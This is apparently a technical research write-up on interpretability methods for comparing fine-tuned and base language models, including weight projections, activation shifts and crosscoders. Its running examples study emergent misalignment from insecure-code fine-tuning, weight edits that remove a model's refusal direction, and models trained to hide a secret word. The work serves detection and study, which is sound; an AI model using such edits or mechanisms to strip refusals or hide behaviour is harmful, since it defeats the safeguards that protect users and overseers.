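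The span of $B$, the set of directions the adapter can write to, doesn't change under mixing either. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors with the same span, the fraction of $v$'s squared length inside it is $\lVert Q^\top v \rVert^2$. A random $v$ has on average $1/d$ of its squared length along each of the $r$ columns, so the chance level is $r/d$, or about 0.6% for a rank-32 adapter in Qwen2.5-32B. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses this chance level to compare pairs of rank-4 subspaces in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Subspaces that separate reckless from cautious speakers in four different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with $4/5{,}120$, or 0.0008, for random subspaces.

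The share of the squared update $BA$ that lies along $v$ is a better default measure than the share of $v$ inside the span of $B$, because the span only shows where the adapter could write. For example, if a rank-2 adapter has $v$ as one column of $B$ and a perpendicular direction as the other, and the matching rows of $A$ have lengths 0.01 and 1, then all of $v$ is inside the span, but only 0.01% of the squared update is along it. That is half the chance level for a width of 5,120. This is a realistic concern, since the rank-64 adapters that Wang and colleagues trained each used essentially a single direction.

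### Why the projection has no sign

Write a rank-one update as $\Delta W = b a^\top$. On an input $z$, its component along $v$ is

$$v^\top \Delta W z = (v \cdot b)(a \cdot z)$$

The share depends only on the angle between $v$ and $b$, so it leaves out $a \cdot z$. If $v \cdot b = 0.6$, an input with $a \cdot z = 5$ moves the stream 3 units towards the behaviour, and an input with $a \cdot z = -5$ moves it 3 units away. Keeping the sign of $v \cdot b$ would not show which way the stream moves, because reversing the signs of both $b$ and $a$ gives the same update.

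*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes the same dependence on inputs in adapters for image generators, where an adapter has no effect on an input orthogonal to all of the update's input directions. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), LoRA adapters had no detectable advantage over constant steering vectors of the same size. This suggests that the variation in strength across inputs may sometimes matter little, though the weights alone can't show whether it matters in a given case.

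Recording the inputs $z$ to each writing matrix recovers the sign. The change in what a matrix adds to the stream splits exactly into two terms:

$$W_{\text{FT}}\, z_{\text{FT}} - W z_{\text{base}} = \Delta W z_{\text{FT}} + W\left(z_{\text{FT}} - z_{\text{base}}\right)$$

The term with $\Delta W$ is the direct contribution of the weight update. The other term is the change in the old weights' output caused by the change in their input. Projecting both onto $v$, averaging over tokens and summing over all matrices before layer $\ell$ gives the signed projection $p_\ell$ of the activation shift, apart from any change in the embedding and bias terms. The $\Delta W$ terms in this sum show how much of the movement along $v$ comes directly from the weight update. In the relay case from the first section, the activations moved 6 units along $v$, and the direct part was zero.

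The recorded inputs also give a version of the share that ignores changes the text never triggers:

$$s_{\text{data}}(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v^\top \Delta W z)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \Delta W z \rVert^2\right]}$$

In the dormant case, 90% of the squared update is along $v$, but $s_{\text{data}}(v)$ on the test prompts is zero. A large gap like this between the two shares suggests that the update writes along $v$ on other kinds of input, which are worth looking for.

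Drake and Eberstadt obtained a sign by running the fully fine-tuned insecure-code model with only the largest singular components of its $\Delta W$ and measuring the resulting activation shift. The shift's cosine with the persona direction was about −0.12 with one component and −0.08 with 32, the same as with the complete update. The movement away from the persona direction therefore comes from the largest components, not from smaller ones cancelling an opposite movement.

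### When a weight update equals a steering vector

A constant steering vector has an exact counterpart among a model's parameters. As *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out, adding $\alpha v$ to a layer's output is the same as adding $\alpha v$ to its bias, a constant vector that some layers add regardless of input. But the writing matrices in Llama and Qwen models have no bias, so an update to them can only imitate a constant vector. The simplest way is

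$$\Delta W = \alpha v\, \frac{\bar z^\top}{\lVert \bar z \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar z$ is the average input. This adds exactly $\alpha v$ on average. If $\bar z$ has length 10 and inputs vary along it with a standard deviation of 2, the strength varies by 20% from token to token. The imitation becomes poor when the average input is small compared with the variation.

An update to matrices that read from the stream can also act like steering. In most current models, the MLP applies a gate matrix $W_g$ and an up-projection $W_u$ to the same activation $h$. The first-order comparison by Adila and colleagues implies that updating these two matrices has the same effect as shifting the incoming activation by $\Delta h$ if

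$$W_g\, \Delta h = \Delta W_g\, h \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_u\, \Delta h = \Delta W_u\, h$$

Usually no single $\Delta h$ satisfies both equations exactly, and the closest solution varies with $h$. If a $\Delta h$ close to a multiple of $v$ approximately satisfies them on most inputs, the MLP behaves as if its input had been steered along $v$. But these matrices don't write to the residual stream, so projecting only the matrices that do could miss the change completely.

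### Changes the projection misses

Reading matrices need their own measure. The share of an update that responds to $v$ is

$$s_{\text{read}}(v) = \frac{\lVert \Delta W v \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2}$$

where $v$ should first go through the learned scaling factors of the normalisation before that matrix and be rescaled to length 1. The chance level is again $1/d$. A high value means that fine-tuning changed how the model responds to $v$, which could produce the behaviour even if activations lie no further along $v$ than before. LoRA on all linear layers, as in the running example, trains five reading matrices in each layer and only two writing ones.

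Normalisation can also reduce the component along $v$ that later layers receive, even when fine-tuning makes the weights write more along $v$. Suppose an activation has length 100 and a component of 10 along $v$. Fine-tuning raises the component to 15 but also lengthens the activation to 200 by writing in other directions. In the normalised copy that later layers read, the component along $v$ falls from 10% of the length to 7.5%.

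Changes in earlier layers, as in the relay case, are probably the largest omission. An experiment by Nadaf suggests this omission matters in practice. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful advice while preventing the writing matrices from updating along the persona subspace. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. When he instead removed the subspace from the residual stream on every forward pass during training, the rate fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%.

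The two interventions differ in other ways besides where they act. The runs with restricted weights trained only the writing matrices, while the others trained all seven kinds of matrix in each layer. Removing the subspace from activations also removes what the base model already had there, and it eliminated the harmful advice that the training data taught directly. Still, the runs with restricted weights show that direct writes along a persona subspace are not necessary for emergent misalignment. A share at or below chance therefore doesn't rule out movement along $v$.

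### Enrichment in the running example

Drake and Eberstadt report the weight projection as enrichment, which is the update's projection onto the persona direction divided by its projection onto random directions. The values combine four training seeds. The last column divides the insecure-code value by the secure-code value.

| Checkpoint | Method | Insecure code | Secure code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
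| Instruct | LoRA | 3.68 | 1.71 | 2.2 |
| Pretrained | LoRA | 3.15 | 1.37 | 2.3 |
| Instruct | Full fine-tuning | 1.43 | 1.45 | 1.0 |
| Pretrained | Full fine-tuning | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.0 |

Only the insecure-code LoRA models became noticeably misaligned, and only they have an enrichment well above that of their secure-code controls. But enrichment can't replace the activation shift, because full fine-tuning on insecure code has an enrichment of 1.43, slightly above chance, even though it moves activations away from the persona direction.

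An enrichment of 3.68 is still a very small part of the update. Drake and Eberstadt don't say whether their ratio compares lengths or squared lengths, but the conclusion is the same either way. If it compares squared lengths, the share along the persona direction is

$$\frac{3.68}{5{,}120} \approx 0.07\%$$

and if it compares lengths, the share is

$$\frac{3.68^2}{5{,}120} \approx 0.26\%$$

More than 99.7% of the squared update lies off the persona axis, so their description of the update as strongly concentrated on that axis is true only relative to a random direction. Nadaf similarly found that the persona component made up 0.3% of the total weight change in published models misaligned by medical, financial or sports advice.

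The activation shift is more concentrated along the persona direction than the weight update is. For the rank-32 instruct model, about 1.2% of the squared shift was along that direction, roughly 5 to 17 times the share in the weight update. Later layers may add to the movement even if their own weights changed little. Averaging over tokens also shrinks any part of the shift that points in different directions on different tokens, while the weight update includes all of it.

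Random directions are a lenient comparison, as the secure-code values above 1 suggest. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes a writing matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_t g_t z_t^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v^\top \Delta W = -\eta \sum_t (v \cdot g_t)\, z_t^\top$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the matrix's output at token $t$. The update writes along $v$ to the extent that moving the stream along $v$ would change the loss. Later layers ignore most random directions, so these have small gradients. A direction that the model uses for anything relevant to predicting text is likely to have larger ones, even if it has nothing to do with the behaviour. Practical optimisers rescale gradients, which complicates the formula without removing this bias.

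The model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave far more misaligned answers than any of the insecure-code models, but its weight update still had an enrichment of 2.00 along an unrelated sentiment direction, compared with 2.40 along the misalignment direction. For the model built on the pretrained checkpoint, the values were 2.01 and 2.16. Drake and Eberstadt treat these results as inconclusive and rely instead on the activation shift, which clearly separated the two directions.

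The structure of the medical update may explain the weak result. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only its largest singular components, misalignment returned gradually as they added more, and approached the full update's rate only at high rank. An update that produces behaviour through many components need not write much along any one direction. The insecure-code LoRA result is stronger. Its enrichment of 3.68 is clearly above the 2.00 that sentiment reached in a different model, but the paper gives no sentiment value for the insecure-code update itself, so this comparison is looser than the one with secure code. The persona direction also came from insecure-code LoRA models, which may have raised the enrichment measured in those models.

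### Testing the projection against a known edit

Studies of fine-tuning rarely know which weight change would produce the behaviour. Glass and colleagues did, because they had suppressed the behaviour themselves by editing the weights. They replaced each attention output matrix and MLP down-projection $W_0$ with

$$W_{\text{edit}} = W_0 - a\, v v^\top W_0$$

where $v$ is the refusal direction. With $a = 1$, the edited matrix writes nothing along $v$. They used this full removal in three Llama models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, and chose a separate strength for each layer in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. In a parallel experiment, they reversed the sign of the edit to amplify a direction for brief answers.

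They then trained all the weights of the edited models in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on 262,144 examples of general instructions, of which they estimate 0.1% contain refusals. The other was reinforcement learning with a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. They did 20 runs, one for each combination of the five models, two edits and two training methods.

The models originally refused an average of 90% of 100 harmful requests. The edit lowered this to 6%, and supervised fine-tuning brought it back up to 61%. The fine-tuning reversed an average of 69% of the edit's effect, from 44% in Llama-3-8B to 100% in SOLAR. The same fine-tuning barely changed the average refusal rate of unedited models. Reinforcement learning reversed only 2% of the edit's effect.

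To see whether training had undone the edit, Glass and colleagues measured the size of the update along $v$ relative to what the original matrix wrote there:

$$u(v) = \frac{\lVert v^\top \Delta W \rVert}{\lVert v^\top W_0 \rVert}$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the fine-tuned weights minus the edited weights. They compared $u(v)$ with its average over 1,000 random directions. They also computed the fraction of the edit $E = W_{\text{edit}} - W_0$ that the update cancelled:

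$$\text{rev} = -\frac{\langle \Delta W, E \rangle}{\lVert E \rVert^2}$$

where $\langle \cdot, \cdot \rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up.

| Edit and training | Edit's effect on behaviour reversed | $u(v)$ | Multiple of random directions | Edit cancelled in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, supervised | 69% | 2.13% | 2.52 | 0.27% |
| Refusal, reinforcement | 2% | 0.71% | 4.06 | 0.04% |
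| Brevity, supervised | 27% | 1.35% | 1.65 | 0.04% |
| Brevity, reinforcement | −3% | 0.65% | 3.45 | 0.01% |

Over all runs, the update along the edited direction was 2.9 times as large as along random directions, but no run cancelled more than 0.79% of the edit. The multiple also did not track how much of the behaviour returned. It was highest for refusal after reinforcement learning, which restored almost no refusal, and lower after supervised fine-tuning, which restored most of it. The comparison is loose because the two methods used different training data and settings, but it shows that an update several times larger along the edited direction than along random ones doesn't imply that the behaviour changed. These multiples are not directly comparable with Drake and Eberstadt's 3.68, because $u(v)$ divides by how much the original matrix wrote along each direction.

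An update can target $v$ without undoing the edit if it writes along $v$ on different inputs than the original matrix did. The row vector $v^\top W_0$ determines on which inputs the original matrix wrote along $v$, and how strongly. In the six runs with full removal, the corresponding row vector of the update, $v^\top \Delta W$, had a mean cosine of only 0.071 with $v^\top W_0$, so the updates wrote along the refusal direction in response to mostly different inputs. A random pattern over 4,096 inputs would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so the updates may have had a slight tendency to restore the original pattern. Glass and colleagues subtract 0.071 from 1 and conclude that about 93% of the update along $v$ points elsewhere, but the figure is 99.5% when measured by squared length, as in the shares above.

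With full removal, the measures have a simple relation:

$$\text{rev} = u(v)\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two row vectors. If $u(v)$ is 2% and the cosine is 0.071, training has cancelled 0.14% of the edit. Glass and colleagues also report a recovery ratio, which measures how much of the original length of $v^\top W$ has returned. It stayed below 2% in every run, and they attribute this to the near-right angle. But a fully edited matrix has $v^\top W_{\text{edit}} = 0$, so its recovery ratio equals $u(v)$ whatever the angle is. In the Llama models the ratio is small because the update along $v$ is small compared with the original weights.

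The study is good evidence that training did not rebuild the old pattern, but weaker evidence that the new writes along $v$ had no part in the recovered refusal. Fine-tuning alters behaviour substantially even though it changes weights by only small percentages in every direction, averaging 0.55% along random ones by the same measure, so a write of 2% that occurs consistently on harmful requests could matter. Glass and colleagues measured only the two kinds of writing matrix they had edited, so new circuits in the reading matrices are another possible explanation for the recovered refusal. Recording $v^\top \Delta W z$ on harmful requests would show how much the weight update writes along $v$ when the model refuses.

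### Comparing complete updates in weight space

An alternative is to build the direction from weights instead of activations. The experimenter fine-tunes the base model twice, once on examples with the behaviour and once on matched examples without it, and subtracts the resulting weights:

$$w = \theta^{+} - \theta^{-}$$

This contrastive weight vector has one entry for every parameter that training changed. Its cosine similarity with the update under test shows whether both change the same weights in the same way. The subtraction used to build the vector removes much of what the model learns from both training sets, such as the answer format.

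The comparison has a sign, because it takes inputs and outputs into account together. For two rank-one updates, the cosine is a product:

$$\cos\!\left(b_1 a_1^\top,\; b_2 a_2^\top\right) = \cos(b_1, b_2)\,\cos(a_1, a_2)$$

Reversing both $b_1$ and $a_1$ leaves the weight cosine unchanged, as it should. Weight cosines tend to be low because they are the product of two cosines, one between the directions the updates write in and one between the inputs they respond to. If both are 0.5, the weight cosine is 0.25. Two fine-tunes that write along the same direction in response to unrelated inputs have a weight cosine of zero, although they have the same share along $v$. The weight cosine also covers the reading matrices, which the share does not.

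This method requires two extra training runs. They should use different examples and a different seed from the fine-tune under test, so that they don't share its peculiarities. The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect, and the cosine counts entries that inputs rarely activate as much as the rest. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, a low-rank approximation of the weight update from reinforcement learning recovered less of the improvement than steering vectors did.

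Chance is an even less useful baseline for comparing weight updates than for projections. Two random updates to a 5,120-by-5,120 matrix have a cosine with a standard deviation of 0.0002, but any two updates from real text can have a much larger cosine. Nadaf compared the first step of fine-tuning with the weight change that would most increase the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code and about 0.000003 for a random direction, but it was 0.023 for harmless chat data and 0.032 for insecure code with the link between prompts and answers destroyed.

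Nadaf did find a difference between insecure code and a matched control, the same code presented as teaching material for a security course. In other studies, the teaching version causes much less misalignment. The first step on the insecure version increased the preference for misaligned answers more than the first step on the teaching version in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The difference was only about 7% of what the two versions had in common, so a weight cosine for insecure code alone would mostly reflect the shared part.

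## Finding the direction with a crosscoder

The cosine and the weight projection both measure how much of a change lies along $v$, but neither shows whether the base model already used that direction. Training a crosscoder can help, because it produces a long list of directions that together account for the activations of both models, with a separate version of each direction for each model. The experimenter then looks for $v$ in the list and compares its two versions.

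### Training a crosscoder

The crosscoder is based on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024 and used them to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found faults in the original training rule and tested an alternative in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025).

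Both models process the same text, and an encoder turns their two activations at one layer into a single number for each latent:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h_{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{FT}} \cdot h_{\text{FT}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then reconstructs both activations from the same numbers:

$$\hat h_{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, g_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h_{\text{FT}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, g_j^{\text{FT}} + c^{\text{FT}}$$

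$g_j^{\text{base}}$ and $g_j^{\text{FT}}$ are the two decoder vectors of latent $j$, and the $c$ terms are constant vectors. Because both models share the activation $f_j$, any difference between the models must appear in the decoder vectors, the constants or the reconstruction error.

Training makes the reconstruction errors small while keeping most latents at zero on any one token. Without that restriction, a dictionary with more vectors than the stream has coordinates could reconstruct every activation perfectly, and its vectors need not mean anything. The original L1 rule adds a penalty to the training loss:

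$$\mu \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert g_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert g_j^{\text{FT}} \rVert\right)$$

where $\mu$ sets how strongly training favours few and short vectors. BatchTopK has no such penalty. In a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(x)\left(\lVert g_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert g_j^{\text{FT}} \rVert\right)$ and sets all other latents to zero. Each token then uses $k$ latents on average, although a complicated token can use more. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

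The relative decoder norm shows which model a latent belongs to:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert g_j^{\text{FT}} \rVert - \lVert g_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert g_j^{\text{FT}} \rVert, \lVert g_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

A latent's relative norm difference is 0 if only the base model has a decoder vector for it, 0.5 if the two models' vectors are equally long, and 1 if only the fine-tuned model has one. Minder and colleagues count latents up to 0.1 as base-only, from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and from 0.9 as fine-tuned-only. A latent at 0.9 therefore counts as fine-tuned-only even though its base vector is a fifth as long as its fine-tuned one.

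### Looking up the steering vector

To find a latent that matches $v$, the experimenter computes the cosine between $v$ and both decoder vectors of every latent. Comparing the two vectors of a matching latent then gives some evidence of what training did.

| Decoder vectors of the matching latent | Relative norm | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, similar lengths | 0.4 to 0.6 | The base model already had the direction, and training left it alone on the inputs where this latent is active |
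| Same direction, fine-tuned vector longer | 0.6 to 0.9 | Training turned up an existing direction |
| Different directions, similar lengths | About 0.5 | The direction for this concept rotated, so a $v$ from one model may fit the other poorly |
| Only the fine-tuned vector has any length | Above 0.9 | Training created the direction, or used an old direction on new inputs |

A relative norm above 0.5 isn't always evidence of amplification. In the chat model that Minder and colleagues studied, activations had larger norms overall, which raised the relative norms of shared latents. A latent's relative norm should therefore be compared with that of the typical shared latent, not just with 0.5.

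A fine-tuned-only latent is the hardest outcome to interpret. Suppose the base model writes along $v$ when it continues a villain's speech, and the fine-tuned model also does so when it answers a question about cooking. On the cooking question, a shared latent would add $v$ to both reconstructions, but only the fine-tuned model writes along $v$ there. A second latent for the cooking question, with $v$ as its fine-tuned vector and zero as its base vector, fits better. This latent has a relative norm of 1 even though the base model already uses the direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish new concepts from existing ones that have become active on different inputs.

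A partial check is to search the other latents for a base decoder vector that points the same way. If one exists, training reused a direction that the base model already had. If none exists, the direction is more plausibly new, though the base model could still represent it as a combination of several latents.

The decoder also shows how much each latent contributes to movement along $v$. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other and averaging over the probe text gives

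$$p = \sum_j \bar f_j\, \frac{\left(g_j^{\text{FT}} - g_j^{\text{base}}\right) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert} \;+\; \text{constant and error terms}$$

where $p$ is the signed projection of the mean activation shift and $\bar f_j$ is the average activation of latent $j$. The rank-32 insecure-code model in the running example moved 8.8 units along the persona direction. If a latent had an average activation of 4, and its base and fine-tuned vectors had components of 1.0 and 1.5 along $v$, it would account for 2 of those units. If most of the movement turned out to be in the error term, the crosscoder would have missed it, and its latents could not show where the movement came from.

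The steering vector breaks up in a similar way. If $v$ comes from the base model's activations, then

$$v = \sum_j \left(\bar f_j^{+} - \bar f_j^{-}\right) g_j^{\text{base}} + \text{error}$$

where $\bar f_j^{+}$ and $\bar f_j^{-}$ are the average activations on examples with and without the behaviour. This is a useful addition to the cosine, because a latent can point along $v$ and yet never be active on the examples that define it.

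### The best match in a large dictionary

Searching a dictionary raises the chance level. A single random direction has a cosine with $v$ whose standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$, but the best of many random directions will do much better. The largest of $D$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2 \ln D}$ standard deviations above its mean, so the best match among $D$ random latents has a cosine near

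$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln D}{d}}$$

The crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B has 73,728 latents in a residual stream of width 2,304. If the latents were random, each one's cosine with the steering vector would have a standard deviation of 0.021, and the formula gives 0.10 for the largest cosine among them. The formula slightly overestimates the typical largest cosine, which is about 0.09, but roughly 6% of random dictionaries of this size would contain a latent above 0.10. For Qwen2.5-32B, the formula gives 0.06 for a dictionary with five latents per coordinate and 0.07 for one with 32.

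In Gemma, a random dictionary would produce a best match of 0.09, but an experimenter who judged that match against the standard deviation for a single direction would think it was more than four standard deviations above chance. The logarithm grows slowly, so ten times as many latents would raise the chance value for Gemma only from 0.10 to 0.11.

The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, but in real activations some are more likely than others. A more realistic baseline is to shuffle the labels on the contrast examples, build a vector from the shuffled groups, and record its best match in the dictionary. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how well the dictionary matches vectors that have the same uneven variance as $v$ but no connection to the behaviour.

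### Latents that only look new

Minder and colleagues compared the pretrained Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, using activations from layer 13 of 26. They trained two crosscoders on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of chat, one with the L1 rule and one with BatchTopK, and set both to use about 100 latents per token. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 latents with a relative norm of at least 0.9. Most of these were artefacts of two faults in the L1 penalty, so the count overstates how many concepts chat training added.

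One fault is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a decoder vector that the base model needs. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the latent's activation is 1. In a simplified version of the loss with squared errors, the best length $s$ for a decoder vector minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a - s)^2 + \mu s, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s = \max(0,\, a - \mu)$$

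where $a$ is the concept's true strength. With $\mu = 0.4$, the chat vector has length 0.6 and the base vector has length 0. The relative norm is then 1 instead of 0.8, and a concept that chat training merely amplified appears to be new.

The other fault is latent decoupling. If both models use the same direction on the same text, a single shared latent should represent it. But the L1 loss doesn't favour the shared latent over a pair of latents, one for each model. The pair reconstructs the activations equally well, and the penalty is the same because it adds up the lengths of the same two decoder vectors in either case. BatchTopK does favour the shared latent, because it limits how many latents can be active and the pair takes up one more than the shared latent.

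In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different text, and some were almost never active together. Those pairs are close to the villain and cooking example, since both models have the direction but use it on different inputs, so counting the chat-only latent as a new direction would be a mistake.

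To detect both faults, they developed latent scaling. It asks how well a latent's fine-tuned decoder vector, multiplied by a single number $\beta$, would explain some set of target vectors $y_i$:

$$\beta_j(y) = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, g_j^{\text{FT}} - y_i \right\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; g_j^{\text{FT}} \cdot y_i}{\lVert g_j^{\text{FT}} \rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

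If the latent is either on or off, $\beta$ is the strength of the concept in the targets multiplied by how often it is present when the latent is active. The useful quantity is the ratio of the base model's $\beta$ to the fine-tuned model's, for two choices of target:

$$\nu_j^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta_j(\text{base error})}{\beta_j(\text{FT error})}, \qquad \nu_j^{r} = \frac{\beta_j(\text{base reconstruction})}{\beta_j(\text{FT reconstruction})}$$

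The error here is what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct without latent $j$. After complete shrinkage, the concept remains in the base model's error, so $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is high. After decoupling, other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model, so $\nu^{r}$ is high. Minder and colleagues count a latent as specific to the chat model if $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^{r}$ is below 0.5.

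They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The table counts a latent as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned-only latents, L1 | False | Fine-tuned-only latents, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
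| Gemma 2 2B chat, further trained on medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further trained by reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

BatchTopK gives far fewer candidates, but nearly all of them pass. In Gemma, it also found 301 latents with both ratios below 0.2, whereas the L1 crosscoder found 13. An experimenter using an L1 crosscoder could therefore easily conclude that fine-tuning had created the direction $v$ when it had only strengthened $v$. If only an L1 crosscoder is available, applying latent scaling to the latents that match $v$ helps prevent this mistake and takes little compute.

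Minder and colleagues then tested whether the selected latents affect behaviour. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat decoder vectors of a chosen set $S$ of latents, and let the chat model's remaining layers process the result:

$$h_S(x) = h_{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, g_j^{\text{FT}}$$

On 512 chat conversations, they measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Of the top 3,176 BatchTopK latents, the half with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap between the base activation and the chat model on the first nine tokens they scored in each reply. The other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with higher relative norms did no better than those with lower ones, but ranking them by latent scaling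 identified the effective ones.

Even the full set of latents closed only 78% of the gap on the early tokens and 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. Failing to find $v$ among the latents is therefore only weak evidence that fine-tuning didn't use it.

The crosscoder's training text also matters. About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on template tokens, which separate the user's messages from the model's replies. A crosscoder for the insecure-code models should therefore be trained on text in both the usual chat template and the plain-text template of the models' training data, because misaligned answers were more common with the plain-text template.

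### Why narrow fine-tuning is harder

BatchTopK found no fine-tuned-only latents in the medical model or the reasoning model. Chat training changes a pretrained model in many ways, but narrower training may cause changes too small or too rare for the crosscoder to learn a separate latent for them. The selection is also biased toward shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it is favored over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the fine-tuned model alone. When they ranked latents separately for each model to remove this bias, they got more chat-only latents, but decoupling increased and the number of genuine chat-only latents did not.

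By a rough calculation, the change from fine-tuning may matter little to the reconstruction. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and found average cosines of 0.96 to 0.999 between activations before and after training. If two activations have equal length and a cosine of $c$, the squared length of their difference is $2(1 - c)$ times the squared length of either one. That is 8% for a cosine of 0.96 and 0.2% for 0.999. Crosscoders commonly leave about 20% of the variance in activations unexplained, so a crosscoder could fail to represent the change from fine-tuning at all and still reconstruct the activations acceptably well.

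In March 2026, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training objective so that the difference between the models counts directly. They reserved 20% of the latents for what the models share and gave these a larger number of active places per token. The other latents have to predict the activation shift:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \Delta h - \sum_{j \notin \text{shared}} f_j \left(g_j^{\text{FT}} - g_j^{\text{base}}\right) \right\rVert^2$$

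This term is added to the usual reconstruction loss with a weight of 0.005, because larger weights made the reconstruction worse. The sum excludes shared latents, so they cannot account for the difference.

Kassem and colleagues also changed the crosscoder's training data. They had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran all the answers through both models. These answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. Text written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to show its new behaviour, so the two models' activations differ more on that text. The method also worked in two settings where they left out the fine-tuning data, which matters for models whose training data is secret.

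The researchers tested the crosscoder on ten fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 9 billion parameters. Six had become misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, two had learned false facts, one hid a secret word and one had learned to like cats from number sequences. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms. They checked whether steering with these latents changed the model's behaviour, and whether the text that activated them most fitted the model's training. In each of the ten models, at least one latent passed. A crosscoder that only reserves shared latents succeeded on six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. The paper gives both counts for the same setting.

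The other methods' failures were misses, since all ten models had real differences to find, although Kassem and colleagues call them false positives. The proper test for false positives is a crosscoder trained on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On their version of the relative norm, where equal lengths again give 0.5, all non-shared latents lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a causal effect. This is reassuring, but it is one run, and two identical models are an easier control than two harmless fine-tunes. For the insecure-code models, a crosscoder trained on the insecure-code and secure-code LoRA models would be a good addition because it would leave out their shared movement back towards the pretrained checkpoint.

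Each misaligned model had two latents of interest. Steering with one made both the fine-tuned and the base model more misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned model less misaligned, though by a smaller amount. Steering with the other made both models refuse even harmless requests. Latents outside the extreme ranks had no consistent effect on behaviour, so large disturbances alone don't explain these results. The base model responded to the misalignment latent, so the mechanisms that turn that direction into behaviour existed before fine-tuning.

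The decoder norms support the same conclusion. When Kassem and colleagues trained a crosscoder without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a relative norm of 52.5, presumably a percentage, which they call comparable to their other runs. At 52.5%, one decoder vector is about 10% longer than the other. This latent would count as shared under Minder and colleagues' cut-offs, so it is not evidence of a new direction.

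It is harder to tell whether these latents rotated. In the same run, the cosines between each latent's two decoder vectors were centred near 0.2. A plausible explanation is that the reserved latents do most of the reconstruction, which leaves the decoder vectors of the others free to differ. Cosines this low would normally suggest that most concepts had changed direction, but narrow fine-tuning is unlikely to do that to a model whose activations barely change. An experimenter who uses Delta-Crosscoder should therefore compare a latent's rotation with that of typical latents, and use the difference $g_j^{\text{FT}} - g_j^{\text{base}}$ to measure its contribution along $v$.

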